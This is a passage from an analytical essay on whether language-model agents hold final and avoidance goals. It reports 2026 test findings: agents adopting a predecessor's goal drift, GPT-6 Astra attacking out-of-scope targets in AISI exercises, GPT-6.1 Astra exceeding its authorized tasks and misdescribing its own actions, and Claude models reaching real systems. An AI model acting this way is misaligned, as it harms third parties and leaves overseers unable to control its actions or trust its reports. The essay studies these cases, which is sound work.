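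*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a simulated stock market, with the goal of maximizing a fictional hedge fund's profits. These agents mostly kept to the goal under pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, as if they were taking over its work. Many of them adopted the drift and did not correct it.

This counts against the idea that an instruction gives a language model a final goal. An agent that wanted profits for their own sake would treat a predecessor's poor trades as mistakes to fix. The agents that continued those trades seem to have treated both the instruction and the record of earlier behaviour as evidence about what to do. An agent whose only standing aim was to follow instructions would also resist pressure, so resistance does not prove that the instruction gave it a final goal.

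The degree of drift varies, however, and the newer models drifted less under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that this improvement has a drawback, because agents currently can't hold a goal for long, which limits the harm a deceptive agent could do.

### Agents that went beyond their limits

One of two findings that drew attention in September 2026 to whether models obey prohibitions came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on simulated targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller scale, completed none.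 After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, complete attacks still occurred occasionally.

OpenAI reported the second finding about a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done.

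The results don't establish that language models can't have avoidance goals. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Assuming the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision, it recognized the limit but gave it too little weight. Agents trained on temporal logic have also obeyed lasting prohibitions in nearly all runs while doing the rest of the task, so learned policies in general are capable of avoidance.

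Training incentives are a more plausible explanation. Suppose that an agent finishes a task 50 per cent of the time if it stays in scope and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A grader awards 1 point for finishing, notices 10 per cent of violations, and deducts $k$ points for each one it notices. Leaving the scope is then worth

$$0.8-0.1k$$

on average, compared with 0.5 for staying inside. If $k=1$, training favours violations, by 0.7 to 0.5. If $k=4$, it favours staying in scope, by 0.5 to 0.4. The agent and the limit are the same in both cases.

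OpenAI's account fits this pattern. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, so the incentive explanation is only a hypothesis.

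The prohibition may also be unclear. OpenAI explains that in an earlier AISI exercise, the agents had live internet access, but nobody had told them how they could and could not use it. Agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and AISI considers the lack of instructions a possible contributing cause. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Likewise, a robot that breaks a real vase after being told that all the vases are props has not shown that it disregards vases.

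The three AISI figures are hard to compare because the agents differ in skill. The chance that an agent completes a violation is the chance that it attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. Suppose two agents each attempt a violation in 40 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts and the other in 15 per cent. Their violation rates would be 30 and 6 per cent, even though they are equally willing to break the rule. In a later AISI test, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from GPT-6 Astra.

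By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that in the company's own tests, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. These results and AISI's can both be correct, because most coding tasks probably offer little reason to break a restriction, while AISI's exercises included targets protected only by an instruction to leave them alone. Average behaviour over many tasks is weak evidence about an avoidance goal, which matters most when breaking it would help the model complete its task.

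AISI gives two caveats about its result: it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A model may disregard the limit if it classifies its environment as simulated. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying only that it is "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing elsewhere.

### Instructions, refusals and final goals

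Chat models also refuse some instructions. A model that won't write a threatening letter to a flatmate understands the request and can write other letters, but its developers have trained it not to adopt that goal.

Companies put a lot of work into training models to refuse requests, which would be unnecessary if refusals came with intelligence alone. This counts against seeing refusals as a sign that good values come with intelligence, as someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis might. OpenAI likewise credits GPT-6 Astra's better results on OpenAI's own tests to changes in training, including the choice of data and the grading of practice runs. If training can move a model towards or away from a goal while leaving its skills largely intact, that modestly supports the thesis.

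The support is modest for two reasons. All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so nobody has seen a model of similar ability trained without it. Refusals also show that a finished model won't pursue every goal its users can express at runtime, though this doesn't count against orthogonality in design.

A refusal may be better evidence of an avoidance goal than obedience to a written prohibition, because the disposition to refuse is present in every conversation and can override the user's request. But the refusal could still be a reflex triggered by certain words. A tester could check for this by seeing whether the model avoids the same outcome when the request looks harmless and the outcome would follow only several steps later.

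Instruction-following provides similar evidence for other goals. When one model persuades people of ten different statements depending on its prompt, or a robot reverses its usual way of clearing a table when told to, the same skills clearly serve different goals. The objection that such an agent has only one aim, to do what it is told, applies equally to goals given as sentences and goals given as tiles. A sentence can describe far more goals than a tile can, but giving an agent a goal in a sentence doesn't make it one of the agent's final goals.

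### What observation can add

Systems in use face situations that no experimenter designed. Heylighen's argument about relevance concerned open worlds, so a robot that follows instructions in a stranger's kitchen partly answers it. Large records can also reveal rare failures. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of test runs that showed signs of internet access. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

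The apparently low rate of four in 9.2 million runs can't be used to estimate how well the models respect limits, because few of those runs may have given the agent an opportunity or a reason to go further than it should. A meaningful estimate would require a count of the occasions on which breaking a limit would have helped.

Outside observers also don't control what a system has learned, and even its developers may not know in detail. Ai and colleagues write that with so much varied data, it is difficult to say which tasks are truly new to their robot. This matters for any claim that a system can take up an arbitrary goal, because a strange instruction may resemble something in its training data. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ in skill, training data and grading, so comparing them can't show which of these caused a difference in their results.

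A developer could separate the causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalizing only one for going out of scope, and then testing both with new limits that they would benefit from breaking. If the penalized copy obeyed the new limits and did everything else as well as the other copy, the failures of 2026 would seem to result from incentives. If it obeyed only the limits it had been trained on, the doubt about avoidance goals would be harder to dismiss.
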